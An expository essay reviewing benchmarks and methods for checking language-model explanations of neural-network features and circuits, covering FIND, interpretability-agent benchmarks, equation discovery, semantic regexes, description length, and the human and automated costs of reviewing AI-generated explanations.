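A tuning curve can show the corner, and plots were part of the search. But the essay describes the spiky peaks as a reliable feature of the data that nobody had noticed, although tuning curves for orientation are among the most familiar plots in neuroscience. One likely reason is spacing. If a cell's width is 20° and the gratings are 30° apart, only one or two points fall near the peak and either curve can pass close to them. The V1 recordings used finely spaced gratings. Another reason is that pointed peaks look like noise. If a researcher lines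 up many cells by the angle at which each happened to respond most, random fluctuations alone will create a spike at the centre of the average, so a careful viewer might well dismiss a real one. (Choosing each cell's preferred angle from half of the trials and plotting the other half avoids this.)

Even a good plot gives only a rough estimate of the exponent p. At x = 0.5, the curve for p = 1.3 is at 0.67 and the curve for p = 1 is at 0.61. This difference is hard to see by eye, but the predicted spectra have exponents of 4.6 and 4. Calculating a spectral exponent to compare with the population's requires a formula that contains p.

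The essay says that the researchers already knew that a high-dimensional code requires tuning curves that are not smooth, and had not told the language model. They could have proved this general theorem without the equation, and someone who knew it could have looked for corners in the plots. The equation specified how the curves depart from smoothness, which gave the researchers a prediction that could have turned out wrong. They could also use it directly in their simulations of fine discrimination, where a label would have been useless and a plotted curve would have needed a formula fitted to it first.

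## Testing language-model explainers where the answer is known

The searches for attention programs and for the cortex equation scored every candidate, but nobody knew the correct answer in advance, so a high score couldn't show whether the language model had found the right description or only a good substitute. To find out, researchers test explainers on systems they already understand, such as a function they wrote themselves or a network they built from a program.

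### Probing a hidden function

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests language-model explainers on 2,275 functions with known definitions. 1,000 take a number and return a number, 1,000 change a piece of text, and 275 imitate parts of a language model, such as a neuron that responds to words about road transport. The explainer can't see a function's definition, so it chooses inputs, runs the function on them and reads the outputs. It then describes the function in words and, for the numeric and text functions, also writes code that imitates it.

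The numeric functions include straight lines, sine waves and square roots. To make them more like the parts of real networks, Schwettmann and colleagues added random noise to some and had small neural networks approximate others. In a further 15% they replaced part of the function with values close to its average. The altered part can be an interval 5 to 20 units long, and the explainer is prompted to report where it begins and ends.

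One published session has GPT-4 investigating this function:

```
f(x) = 5.2 − 4.5 · tanh(1.065 · (x − 5.7))
```

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so f is 9.7 for small x and 0.7 for large x, with a drop centred on 5.7. GPT-4 first tried five inputs and got 9.7 at 0 and 0.7 at 128. Six more showed that the drop lay between −50 and 50, so it ran every whole number in that range. This was a sensible search, and the outputs showed the drop clearly. But GPT-4 then described a fall between −6 and 0, with some noise that the function doesn't have. Its code contains the same mistake:

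| x | Function | GPT-4's code |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 9.70 | 9.70 |
| −3 | 9.70 | 7.45 |
| 0 | 9.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 8.05 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 3.81 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 1.23 | 0.70 |

Schwettmann and colleagues scored numeric code by its average squared error between −128 and 128, divided by the average square of the function's own values, and counted a score below 0.1 as a success. GPT-4's code scores about 0.04 by this formula, because it is wrong on only about 14 of the 256 units in that range. It would still pass if it had the right shape but put the drop 15 units too early.

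The choice of divisor also affects which programs pass. For the function 20 + 3 sin x, a program that always returns 20 scores about 0.01 and passes. Dividing by the variance, as is more usual, would give that program a score of 1 and GPT-4's code a score of about 0.10, which is at the threshold. Code can also pass while ignoring an altered interval. If 20 units on the high side of the tanh function had been replaced by the average, code that ignored the change would score about 0.03. The success rates for numeric functions are therefore probably too high.

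### Where words and code came apart

GPT-4 succeeded on 33% of the numeric functions, GPT-3.5 on 12%, and two Llama 2 models on 1% or fewer. On the text functions, GPT-4's code succeeded 23% of the time and its descriptions in words 82%.

This gap reflects differences between the tests more than differences between the formats. The code had to reproduce the function's outputs exactly on test inputs. To score a description, Schwettmann and colleagues gave it to another language model with three input–output pairs, one from the function and two from other functions, and that model had to pick the pair that fitted the description. Random guessing succeeds a third of the time, and the Llama 2 models scored the same.

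A function that advances the last letter of a word and then reverses the word turns "apple" into "flppa". The description "reverses the word" is wrong but good enough to pick "flppa" over "APPLE" and "bpple". Code based on the same description returns "elppa" and fails. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that vague descriptions pass their test for words more easily than their test for code. They didn't run the test for words on the numeric functions, so the benchmark doesn't show how well words describe a curve.

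The tests of neuron-like functions also miss gradations. The road-transport function returns about 0.98 for "car" and "bus", 0.54 for "scooter", 0.41 for "bicycle" and 0.13 for "train". GPT-4 described it as selective for ground transportation vehicles, which doesn't explain why "bicycle" gets 0.41. The test checks only whether the description picks out the right concept. GPT-4 passed it on 56% of these functions when it started without example words, and on 89% when it started with ten, two of them related to the concept. Without examples, it tended to begin with words like "apple" and "dog", which give no information about a function that responds to arachnids.

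GPT-4 may also have done badly on numeric functions because it had to write the constants itself. *LLM-SR* leaves the constants to an optimiser, and when the optimiser was removed, the scaled squared error on one problem rose from 0.0000002 to 0.38. An explainer with a curve-fitting tool could have located the drop in the tanh function from the data it had already collected.

### Circuits built from programs

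The three 2026 benchmarks of interpretability agents described here use parts of transformers instead of repeating the numeric test. These parts are closer to what researchers want explained.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers, each trained to follow the steps of a known program, so the program gives the correct role of each part. One transformer computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. A block of neurons in its first layer marks each x, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

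The agent receives example inputs and outputs and a list of the parts that matter. The 84 networks have 163 such parts in total. For each part, the agent inspects the activations, proposes a role, and writes code for an experiment that could refute the proposal, with up to three attempts. It then assigns the part to one of five categories and describes the part's role and the whole task in words. Two language models graded the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade.

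| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions, 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 parts are in one category, "mapper", and an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%. Describing the parts is harder than categorizing them. Qwen put two thirds of the parts in the right category but got only a quarter of the marks for describing them.

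Correct task descriptions are weak evidence that an agent understood the network. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their fixed sequence of steps. It described the task correctly as often as their own agent did (77%), but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

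The agents usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. Failures came later, when experiments didn't test the whole claim or code crashed. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but nearly half of its code runs failed. Without experiments, the share of tasks described correctly fell from 75% to 65% for Claude and from 83% to 69% for Gemini, but by at most three points for GPT-5.4 and Qwen.

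Khan and colleagues also tested explanations of an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, adding three numbers. They had worked out the roles of ten of its parts by hand. Human raters judged that Claude described eight correctly and two partly, GPT-5.4 six correctly and three partly, and Gemini only one correctly. Gemini often mistook activity that only correlated with the answer for a cause of it. The reference roles mostly concern which parts carry the numbers to the last token and which are redundant, so an agent could describe them all correctly without noticing whether the model represents the numbers on a helix.

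### Answers the agent already knows

Circuits from the research literature seem a natural test for an agent because human experts have already explained them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six such circuits, in models from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B. The agent made about 14 tool calls on average to study each part of a circuit. GPT-5 then matched the agent's explanations to those of the human researchers, and the agent looked competitive with the experts.

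However, a version of the system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one go did about as well. One reason is that the model had memorized at least one of the answers. The best-known of the six circuits completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the attention heads by layer and number, with their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

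This would have been easy to overlook because Claude didn't mention recognising the task during the analysis, rarely used the published terms, and still made mistakes. For other circuits, it couldn't recite the findings but could guess something similar from the prompts alone. For example, a sentence about objects in boxes suggests what a model must do to complete it.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude was using the experimental results or reciting from memory by mixing the real results with scrambled ones. If Claude were only reciting, scrambling would not affect its scores. The scores fell sharply once scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mix, so Claude was using the evidence. Below that level, the scores barely fell. Claude may have recognised the pattern through the noise or filled the gaps from memory, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

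The human answers can also be wrong or incomplete, so a benchmark based on them can penalize an agent for correctly disagreeing with them. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's results didn't support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

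Khan and colleagues left the Mary-and-John task out of their benchmark because the agents' models might recall the answer. They also chose a Llama circuit published after those models' reported training cutoffs. This safeguard stops working once new models train on newer papers. The helix in GPT-J has been public since early 2025, so an explainer that now proposes periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 for number tokens may be recalling them from its training data.

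### Swapping parts with the same description

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same thing, replacing one with the other should barely change the model's behaviour. They replaced the weights that determine where one head attends with those of another head, and separately did the same for the weights that determine what it copies. After each replacement they measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, then averaged the two changes to get a distance between the heads.

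An agent's descriptions sort the heads into groups by role, and heads in the same group should be close to one another and far from heads in other groups. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. On the five tasks tested, the groups from the original papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. The score therefore separates sensible groupings from random ones, but even the original papers' groups aren't very distinct.

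The check tests only how heads are grouped, so three interchangeable heads would still pass if an agent gave them all the same wrong description. For continuous quantities, though, the check could reveal differences that a short label leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku has several heads that detect the end of a line, each with a different offset, and one label might fit them all. Exchanging two of them would shift the point at which each responds, which would probably change the model's line-break predictions. The check could also be applied to autoencoder features that share a label but peak at different positions. Haklay and colleagues tested only attention heads in tasks about words, names and objects.

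### Finding one feature in a dictionary

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual problem by giving an agent a concept, such as Portuguese text or descriptions of symptoms, and asking it to find the feature that best represents that concept among the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent writes test texts, sees which features they activate, and submits one feature. Tan and colleagues compared this feature with an expert's choice on three measures: how strongly it responds to the concept relative to other features, how well it separates the concept from similar texts, and how much adding its direction to the residual stream moves the model's output towards the concept.

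Ten agents each ran three times on each of 20 concepts. Kimi K3 scored 65.8 overall, Claude Opus 5 65.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 65.0, which is a tie given the variation between runs. The expert's features scored 85.6. Most of the agents' shortfall comes, in roughly equal parts, from steering and from how strongly the features respond relative to others. On steering, the best agent, Grok 4.6, scored 31.5 and the expert 57.8. On relative strength, Claude Opus 5 did best with 75.4, against 100 for the expert. On separating texts, Kimi K3 scored 92.9 and the expert 98.9.

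The agents often designed good experiments and then misread the results. When Claude Opus 5 looked for the feature for cats, it found one whose activation was 33 on sentences about cats, 44 on "Copycat killer" and 25 on "Catalytic converter". It concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat" and rejected it. But when looking for Portuguese, the same model submitted a feature whose activation was higher on the English translation of a sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese original (3.8). GLM-5.2 dismissed as negligible an activation of 70 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and submitted the feature as one for symptoms.

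The concepts Tan and colleagues name are kinds of text, such as languages, tax filings and property listings. Their separation score measures whether activations are higher on one kind of text than on another, so a feature that rises gradually and one that switches on abruptly can get the same score. The benchmark shows how well agents find evidence for a label, but it has little bearing on whether they could write down a tuning curve.

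### Writing formulas or steering a search

In equation-discovery benchmarks, which deal with continuous quantities directly, the explainer receives a table of numbers and must find the formula behind it. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, asked which part of this work a language model should do. In their system, LLM-PySR, a language model chooses the variables, the permitted operations and the maximum depth of the formula. PySR, a conventional symbolic regression program, then searches for formulas and fits the constants, and fixed numerical rules determine which formulas are kept. The results go back to the language model, which revises its choices for up to ten rounds.

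They compared this with several alternatives on 74 physics formulas, using GPT-5.1 in every system that needs a language model. Accuracy is the share of test predictions within 10% of the true value, and error is the average squared error divided by the variance.

| System | Accuracy | Error | Tokens per formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model steers the search (LLM-PySR) | 95.8% | 0.034 | 91,000 |
| Model steers the search and picks the winners | 95.2% | 0.030 | 103,000 |
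| PySR alone | 92.2% | 0.104 | none |
| Model writes the formulas, in the same pipeline | 89.2% | 0.387 | 450,000 |
| LLM-SR | 89.2% | 0.051 | 2,208,000 |
| DrSR, another system in which the model writes formulas | 66.5% | 0.169 | 2,835,000 |

LLM-PySR was more accurate than LLM-SR with about 4% of the tokens, because its language model writes a short list of permitted operations instead of hundreds of candidate programs. PySR without any language model came within four percentage points of the best accuracy and was more accurate than LLM-SR, though its error was not lower. The language model therefore helped only modestly on these formulas. Letting it choose the winning candidates made little difference here, although Xie and colleagues report that it chose poorly on one of seven harder formulas.

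The token comparison is probably somewhat unfair to LLM-SR. Xie and colleagues ran it at its default of 2,500 candidates, but *LLM-SR* reports low errors on formulas of this kind within 20 rounds of four candidates, even with the much older GPT-3.5. Stopping early might have removed much of the difference.

Steering has its own risk, which Xie and colleagues describe mathematically. A smaller set of operations makes the search easier, but if the model leaves out an operation that the true formula needs, PySR can't recover the formula in that round. For the invented bell-shaped feature, if the model allowed only addition and multiplication, PySR could produce only polynomials like the earlier parabola.

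### Why famous formulas are a weak test

The 74 formulas come from the Feynman Lectures on Physics and appear many times in language models' training data, either from the Lectures or from other textbooks. If a table has columns for two masses, a distance and a force, a model can write Newton's law of gravitation without using the numbers. A correct answer then shows that the model can recall physics, but not that it could find an unknown formula.

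*LLM-SR* reports two signs that language models may be recalling the Feynman formulas. The method's errors dropped much more abruptly on those formulas than on problems invented for the paper, and the language model Mixtral was less uncertain when writing answers to the Feynman problems. The paper therefore introduces four tests that should be harder for a model to recall. Two are oscillators with unusual combinations of forces, one is bacterial growth with altered effects of temperature and acidity, and one uses measurements of how aluminium stretches at different temperatures, for which no standard formula exists.

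On these problems, the method with GPT-3.5 beat PySR. Its scaled error was 0.026 against PySR's 1.01 for bacterial growth outside the range of the training data, and 0.052 against 0.130 for aluminium. But Xie and colleagues report that systems in which the language model writes the formulas did very badly on the same two problems. The studies used different language models and measures, and a formula with a low squared error can still miss the 10% band where the true values are close to zero. Even so, the disagreement is a reason not to rely on either ranking.

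The oscillators show how quickly such a test can become outdated. In 2024, *LLM-SR* introduced the first one, which was designed to be unlike any well-known system. Two years later, Xie and colleagues count it among the standard structures that a language model can retrieve from memory. Either the formula was more familiar than its designers thought, or it has become familiar since publication. A benchmark may therefore need new formulas for each generation of language models.

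A model's familiarity with a curve isn't always a problem, as the search in mouse cortex showed, but it matters when researchers use the score to predict how the model will do on an unfamiliar curve.

### What a test for continuous features would need

Only FIND's numeric functions and the equation benchmarks test whether an explainer gets the shape of a curve right, and both supply the input variable. An explainer of a language model has to discover which variable a feature depends on, such as the number of characters since the last line break. The agent benchmarks do require the explainer to search for what a part of the model responds to, but they score the answer only as a category, a role or a kind of text.

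A test could combine the two with functions like the Python one for the invented feature, which works from raw text. To prevent recall, the function could depend on a quantity that nobody has reported in a network, such as the number of characters since the last comma. The explainer would see only texts and activations. Its code would be scored by the error relative to the variance, on texts chosen to cover the sides of the curve, which would be stricter than FIND's numeric score. The description "active a little way after a comma" would probably be enough to pick the right text out of three, but it is too vague to turn into code that would pass this test.

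## What people can read and check, and what it costs

An explanation that passes a strict test is still of little use if people can't read it. Huang and colleagues expected people to need training to read anything more exact than ordinary English. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested such a language on human readers.

### A formal language for text patterns

A semantic regex uses a few building blocks to describe the text that activates a feature. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches a word and its grammatical variants, and a field matches any word in a category. Blocks can follow one another, form alternatives, or apply only in a certain context. For example, the first line below matches times followed by "p.m.", and the second matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies".

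```
[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]
@{:context politics:}([:field color:])
```

These regex descriptions did about as well as English labels on automatic scores and were shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two English methods. When the explainer was given different sample texts for the same feature, it produced an identical regex 33.6% of the time. The English methods produced identical labels 12.2% and 0% of the time.

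For the reading test, Boggust and colleagues recruited 24 AI experts from their own organisation and chose 12 features of GPT-2. Each participant received English descriptions of three features and regexes for three others. For each feature, participants wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. Participants did as well or better with the regex than with the English description on 9 of the 12 features.

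The result is encouraging but modest. Each description was seen by only six people on average. If the two formats were equally good, regexes would still win on at least 9 of 12 features about 7% of the time, and here ties counted as wins for regexes. Boggust and colleagues also picked features whose descriptions were accurate in both formats, so the study measures how well people read accurate descriptions but not how often descriptions are accurate.

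Participants made mistakes with both English descriptions and regexes. One feature responds to "expected to", and its English description added that the phrase signals anticipation. One participant, trying to write a near miss that would not activate the feature, therefore used the phrase in a sentence that didn't anticipate anything, but the sentence activated the feature strongly. The regex for this feature gave only the words. For a feature that responds to days of the week within full sentences, the regex did worse than the English description. People took the regex to mean "days of the week" and wrote "Monday" on its own, which activated the feature only slightly.

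After a short introduction and one example, the participants asked more questions about the English descriptions than about the regexes. Huang and colleagues' worry about training therefore seems too pessimistic for a language this small.

However, a regex either matches a piece of text or doesn't, so it can't express that "Monday" activates a feature less than a sentence about Monday does. The language also has no building block that counts characters, so it can't describe the invented position feature. The scoring rule wouldn't suit that feature either, because someone who wrote one text ending at position 40 and another ending at position 3 would get nearly full marks whether they had read the bell-curve formula or the label "active near the middle of the line".

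### Reading formulas and plots

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, measured how well people read equations. They generated 1,000 random formulas from arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines, and posted multiple-choice questions about them online. The questions asked for the output at given inputs, the matching graph, or the behaviour over an interval, such as whether the formula stays bounded. They collected 2,672 answers, eight from each of 334 responses.

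They multiplied the share of correct answers by people's average confidence, and fitted this simple model to the result, in percent:

```
score = 79.1 − 0.2·s − 0.5·o − 3.4·f − 4.5·g
```

Here s is the number of symbols in the formula, o the number of operations, f the number of operations other than +, −, × and ÷, and g the number of times one of those other operations acts directly on another. Adding a constant to a formula lowers its score by 0.9 points, because it adds two symbols and one operation. Applying a sine to a square root lowers it by 8.6 points.

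The model is rough, and accounts for about half of the variation in scores, with an average error of 26%. The respondents came largely from universities and an online mathematics forum, and the formulas were not tied to any subject. A neuroscientist who knows tuning curves would probably read the formula for a bell curve faster than one would expect from its symbol count. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021) accounts for differences between readers by learning a separate estimate of readability for each user.

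The closest evidence on plots comes from *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024). A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts by adding up one curve for each input variable, and each curve looks much like a tuning curve. In the study, 57 people rated the mental effort of reading 144 such plots, and a simple model based on the number of kinks could predict their ratings. The ratings measure perceived effort, and people can misread a plot that feels easy.

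*Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots* (2025) gave 83 people a chart, a long text description, or both. Accuracy with text alone did not differ significantly from accuracy in the other two conditions. But UpSet plots show how sets overlap, and they contain mostly counts, which are easy to write in a sentence, while a curve would be harder to put into words. *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012) tested the same 20 people in one experiment on projections and another on 30 formulas, but the formulas were made up, so people never saw the same relationship in both formats.

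None of these experiments covers code or had people predict a neural network's activations from a formula, a program, a tuning curve or a projection. The medical experts in *Explanations that Transfer* did predict activations, but from labels. The view that a tuning curve is easier to read than a formula for the same feature is reasonable, but these studies don't test it. Researchers could test it inexpensively by giving each participant one format for a position feature, showing them new texts, asking for the activation as a number, and recording the error and the time taken.

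### Description length

When researchers have no readers to ask, they often use an explanation's length as a substitute for readability. It is then hard to decide how much accuracy a longer explanation must add to be worth it. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) explains how to measure length and accuracy on one scale. The data are encoded as a message containing a formula and the corrections it still needs, and the best formula is the one that makes the whole message shortest. The message's length is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

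Virgolin, Desmond and colleagues (2026), in *Automodel*, a set of instructions that lets coding agents search for scientific models, use this version:

```
DL = −ln L
     + Σ ( ½·ln I + ln|θ| ) − (k/2)·ln 3
     + n·ln c + Σ ln|integers|
```

The first line is the length of the corrections. L is the probability that the formula assigns to the data, so a better fit makes this term smaller. The second line is the length of the k fitted constants. A constant θ takes more digits to write if it is large or if the data determine it precisely, and I measures that precision. The third line is the length of the formula's structure. If the formula is drawn as a tree, n is the number of nodes and c is the number of distinct symbols in it. Each node could hold any of the c symbols, so naming one takes ln c nats.

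With four distinct symbols, each added node raises the formula's complexity penalty by ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. To justify the node, −ln L must fall by more than that, so the data must become more than four times as probable. Adding a term θ·x takes four nodes, for the plus sign, the multiplication sign, θ and x. If the formula already uses all four symbols, these nodes add 5.5 nats, before counting the penalty for the value of θ. The data must then become more than 256 times as probable to offset the nodes alone.

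The same calculation applies to the exponent in the cortex equation. A fixed exponent of 2 takes ln 2, or 0.7 nats, to encode. If the data for one cell give an exponent of 1 with a standard error of 0.05, then I is about 400, and the fitted exponent takes 2.4 nats to encode. Fitting the exponent is worthwhile if it makes that cell's data at least about six times as probable as fixing it at 2 does.

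In a case study in *Automodel* on how common galaxies of different masses are, a formula scored better than the best published one despite fitting the data worse. The discovered formula had 13 nodes against 23 for the published one, and its fit was 9.2 nats worse. Its total score was still 23.5 nats better because its structure and constants took about 33 nats less to describe. Refitting the published formula would cut that lead to about 10 nats. On a second version of the same measurements, which estimated the galaxies' brightness differently, the shorter formula's fit was 109 nats worse and its total score was clearly worse.

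Applying the score to a neural network raises two difficulties. The score depends on the choice of symbols, as Desmond points out. The tangent scores 1.4 nats when written as tan(x), with two nodes and two symbols, but 6.9 when written as sin(x)/cos(x), with five nodes and four symbols. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022), which introduced this version of the score, also acknowledges that the score treats all operators equally, although some are simpler or more common than others.

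The amount of data is a bigger problem. An astronomer has a fixed number of galaxies, but anyone can run a language model on more text. Suppose a longer formula improves the fit by only 0.001 nats per token. Over 10 million tokens that adds up to 10,000 nats, enough to outweigh the penalty for about 7,200 extra nodes at 1.4 nats each. With enough text, almost any real improvement in fit would outweigh the penalty for almost any added length. Researchers would have to fix the number of tokens in advance for the score to keep explanations short.

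The description length of GPT-J's number helix also has to include its 36,864 constants, because the nine functions can't predict any activation without them. At two nats per number, the constants take about 74,000 nats to write out. If PCA fitted equally well, the helix's description would be only about 1,650 nats shorter than PCA's. That difference is the length of PCA's 900 coordinates minus the length of the nine functions.

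### Short formulas that are hard to read

A low description length doesn't make a formula readable. The next table applies the score's structure and integer terms, and Virgolin and colleagues' readability model from 2020, to two invented formulas:

| Formula | Nodes | Length in nats | Predicted readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x + 3y − 2z + 7 | 13 | 31 | 73.5 |
| sin(cos(sin(√x))) | 5 | 7 | 49.0 |

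The second formula is much shorter, but few people could sketch it or estimate its value at x = 8 in their heads. Evaluating the first takes only three multiplications and some addition. A sine adds the same description length whether it is inside a cosine or next to one, but the nesting makes the second formula hard to sketch or estimate.

Fitted constants can also be hard to interpret. In another *Automodel* case study, on how wheat yields respond to fertilizer, the agents reduced the average error by a factor of about four on one field and about ten on the other, compared with an earlier automatic method. But their formulas for the second field have eight constants, and different sets of constants can produce nearly the same curve. The researchers warn against interpreting individual constants and acknowledge that the added complexity may make the equations harder to interpret.

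### The length of a proof

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) judges an explanation by a different length, that of the proof it makes possible about the network. Running a network on every example in a dataset proves exactly how well it does on that dataset, but takes the most computation. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with less computation. For example, there are 10,000 problems a + b with both numbers between 0 and 99. If a researcher could prove with little computation that a network's answer depends only on the sum, 199 runs would be enough, one for each possible sum.

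This measure has an advantage over description length, which only compares an explanation with recorded activations. A proof has to follow from the network's weights, so an explanation that reaches the right outputs by the wrong steps doesn't help shorten the proof. A proof of this kind would be about the network itself, unlike the correctness proof for Michaud and colleagues' binary adder, which was about the extracted program.

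The researchers worked out how to build such a proof from a crosscoder, which describes the activations at many layers with one set of features. The proof bounds the difference between the real activations and the crosscoder's version, layer by layer:

```
error after layer  ≤  K · (error before layer) + new error
```

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. The new error arises partly because several features act on the same neuron, while the simple version of the proof assumes that one feature controls each neuron. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 80%, but the error in reconstructing the activations grew by 20%.

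For a whole network, the resulting bound is still vacuous, meaning true but too loose to be useful. This can happen because the bound allows for magnification at every layer. If K were 2 throughout, the bound would allow an error of 0.01 to grow to about 20 after eleven more layers, even if the real error stayed small. The bound is informative within a single block of neurons. Proofs that cover entire networks have so far worked for toy transformers, where people wrote them by hand. One earlier study found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same proof length.

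Proof length also has little to do with readability. A computer can check a million-step proof, and a short proof may depend on inequalities that most readers don't understand. Proof length measures how much an explanation simplifies checking a network, which may not help a person predict the activation on a new sentence.

### The hours

If people do the checking, their time is the main expense. If each explanation takes ten minutes to check, the 1,664 Python programs that a language model wrote for attention heads would take 277 hours, or about seven working weeks. A million feature labels would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, checking the programs would cost about $14,000, compared with $150 to write them. Checking the labels would cost about $8.3 million, compared with about $200 to write them.

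The ten-minute figure is a guess. Boggust and colleagues' survey took about ten minutes for six descriptions, including the instructions, so writing four test phrases for a label takes under two minutes on average. At that pace, a million labels would take about 28,000 hours. This covers reading and using the labels but not checking them, which also requires running the network on the phrases and deciding what a mismatch implies.

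The amount a person has to read depends more on the number of separate explanations than on the number of features. If one bell-curve formula fits a thousand features, a person can read the formula once and look through a table of centres and widths. The cortex equation describes many neurons this way. With a thousand English labels, the person would have to read each one and might not notice that the features belonged together.

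Software companies already face a similar imbalance between writing and checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and their number had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

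| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality, and the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. But He and colleagues caution that such measures miss defects and maintenance problems, and that the company was unusually well placed to adopt AI. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people write with AI in open-source projects close without explicit review.

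Errors in explanations of networks are probably harder to catch than errors in code. Faulty code eventually crashes or a customer complains, and then somebody reverses the change. A wrong feature label breaks nothing, so it can stay in a public database for years, and a flat error rate after release would be weak evidence of the labels' quality.

### What each kind of check misses

Automatic tests take the least effort of any check. A computer can run every formula or program, including all 1,664 programs, on new text and compare the results with the network. But the tests miss errors that would appear only if the test text varied in other ways. If every line has the same width, as in T-Tech's texts, a program that counts from the last line break and one that counts back from the margin could both pass. Automatic tests also don't show whether a person would understand the program, or whether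 its steps resemble the network's.

Reviewers can save time by estimating the error rate from a random sample. If they check 300 explanations, which takes 50 hours, and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. This holds for 1,664 programs and for a million labels, but 1% of a million is 10,000 wrong labels, and the reviewers wouldn't know which ones. Random samples also miss rare kinds of feature. Gurnee and colleagues found ten position features in a dictionary of 10 million, and a random sample of 300 would have about a 0.03% chance of including any of them. Reviewers interested in continuous features therefore need to pick them out first, for example by measuring every feature on text wrapped at known widths and sampling from those with smooth tuning curves.

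A second language model can review every explanation at a manageable price. Boggust and colleagues estimate that writing regexes for all of the roughly 320,000 GPT-2 features costs $65 with a small model and $1,088 with a larger one, and reviewing them should cost a similar amount. The main risk is that the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the explainer. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 labels are wrong. A reviewer that catches 80% of them leaves 40, but one that makes most of the same mistakes as the explainer and catches only 20% approves the other 160. This can happen when both models remember the same published work. Haklay and colleagues, for example, found signs that both the explainer and the judge knew a published circuit.

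A model reviewer may also be biased towards English over more exact formats. In the regex study, models sometimes misinterpreted the language's building blocks, both when writing descriptions and when scoring them, whereas people generally understood the language after one example. A model reviewer could therefore reject a correct explanation because its notation is unfamiliar. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers of code, so there is little evidence on how well such reviewers judge explanations.

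Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose examining the people responsible for an explanation, whereas the checks above examine the explanation itself. An independent auditor would pick a piece of AI-assisted research and question the team about it, much as in a thesis defence, without letting them use AI during the meeting. If the team couldn't show enough understanding, work that depended on that piece would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people check more carefully beforehand. The audits would take little time because auditors only sample the research, but sampling can miss rare problems.

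Their scheme would have to change before it could apply to explanations of networks. It requires deep understanding of a project's design and code, but no more than the field's general knowledge of a model's internals, which are what these explanations describe. An auditor could instead ask for predictions. For the invented position feature, the auditor might ask what its activation is at position 46, and whether its peak would move if the text were wrapped at 120 characters. Someone who has read the formula can answer both questions on paper, while someone who only approved the label would have to guess.
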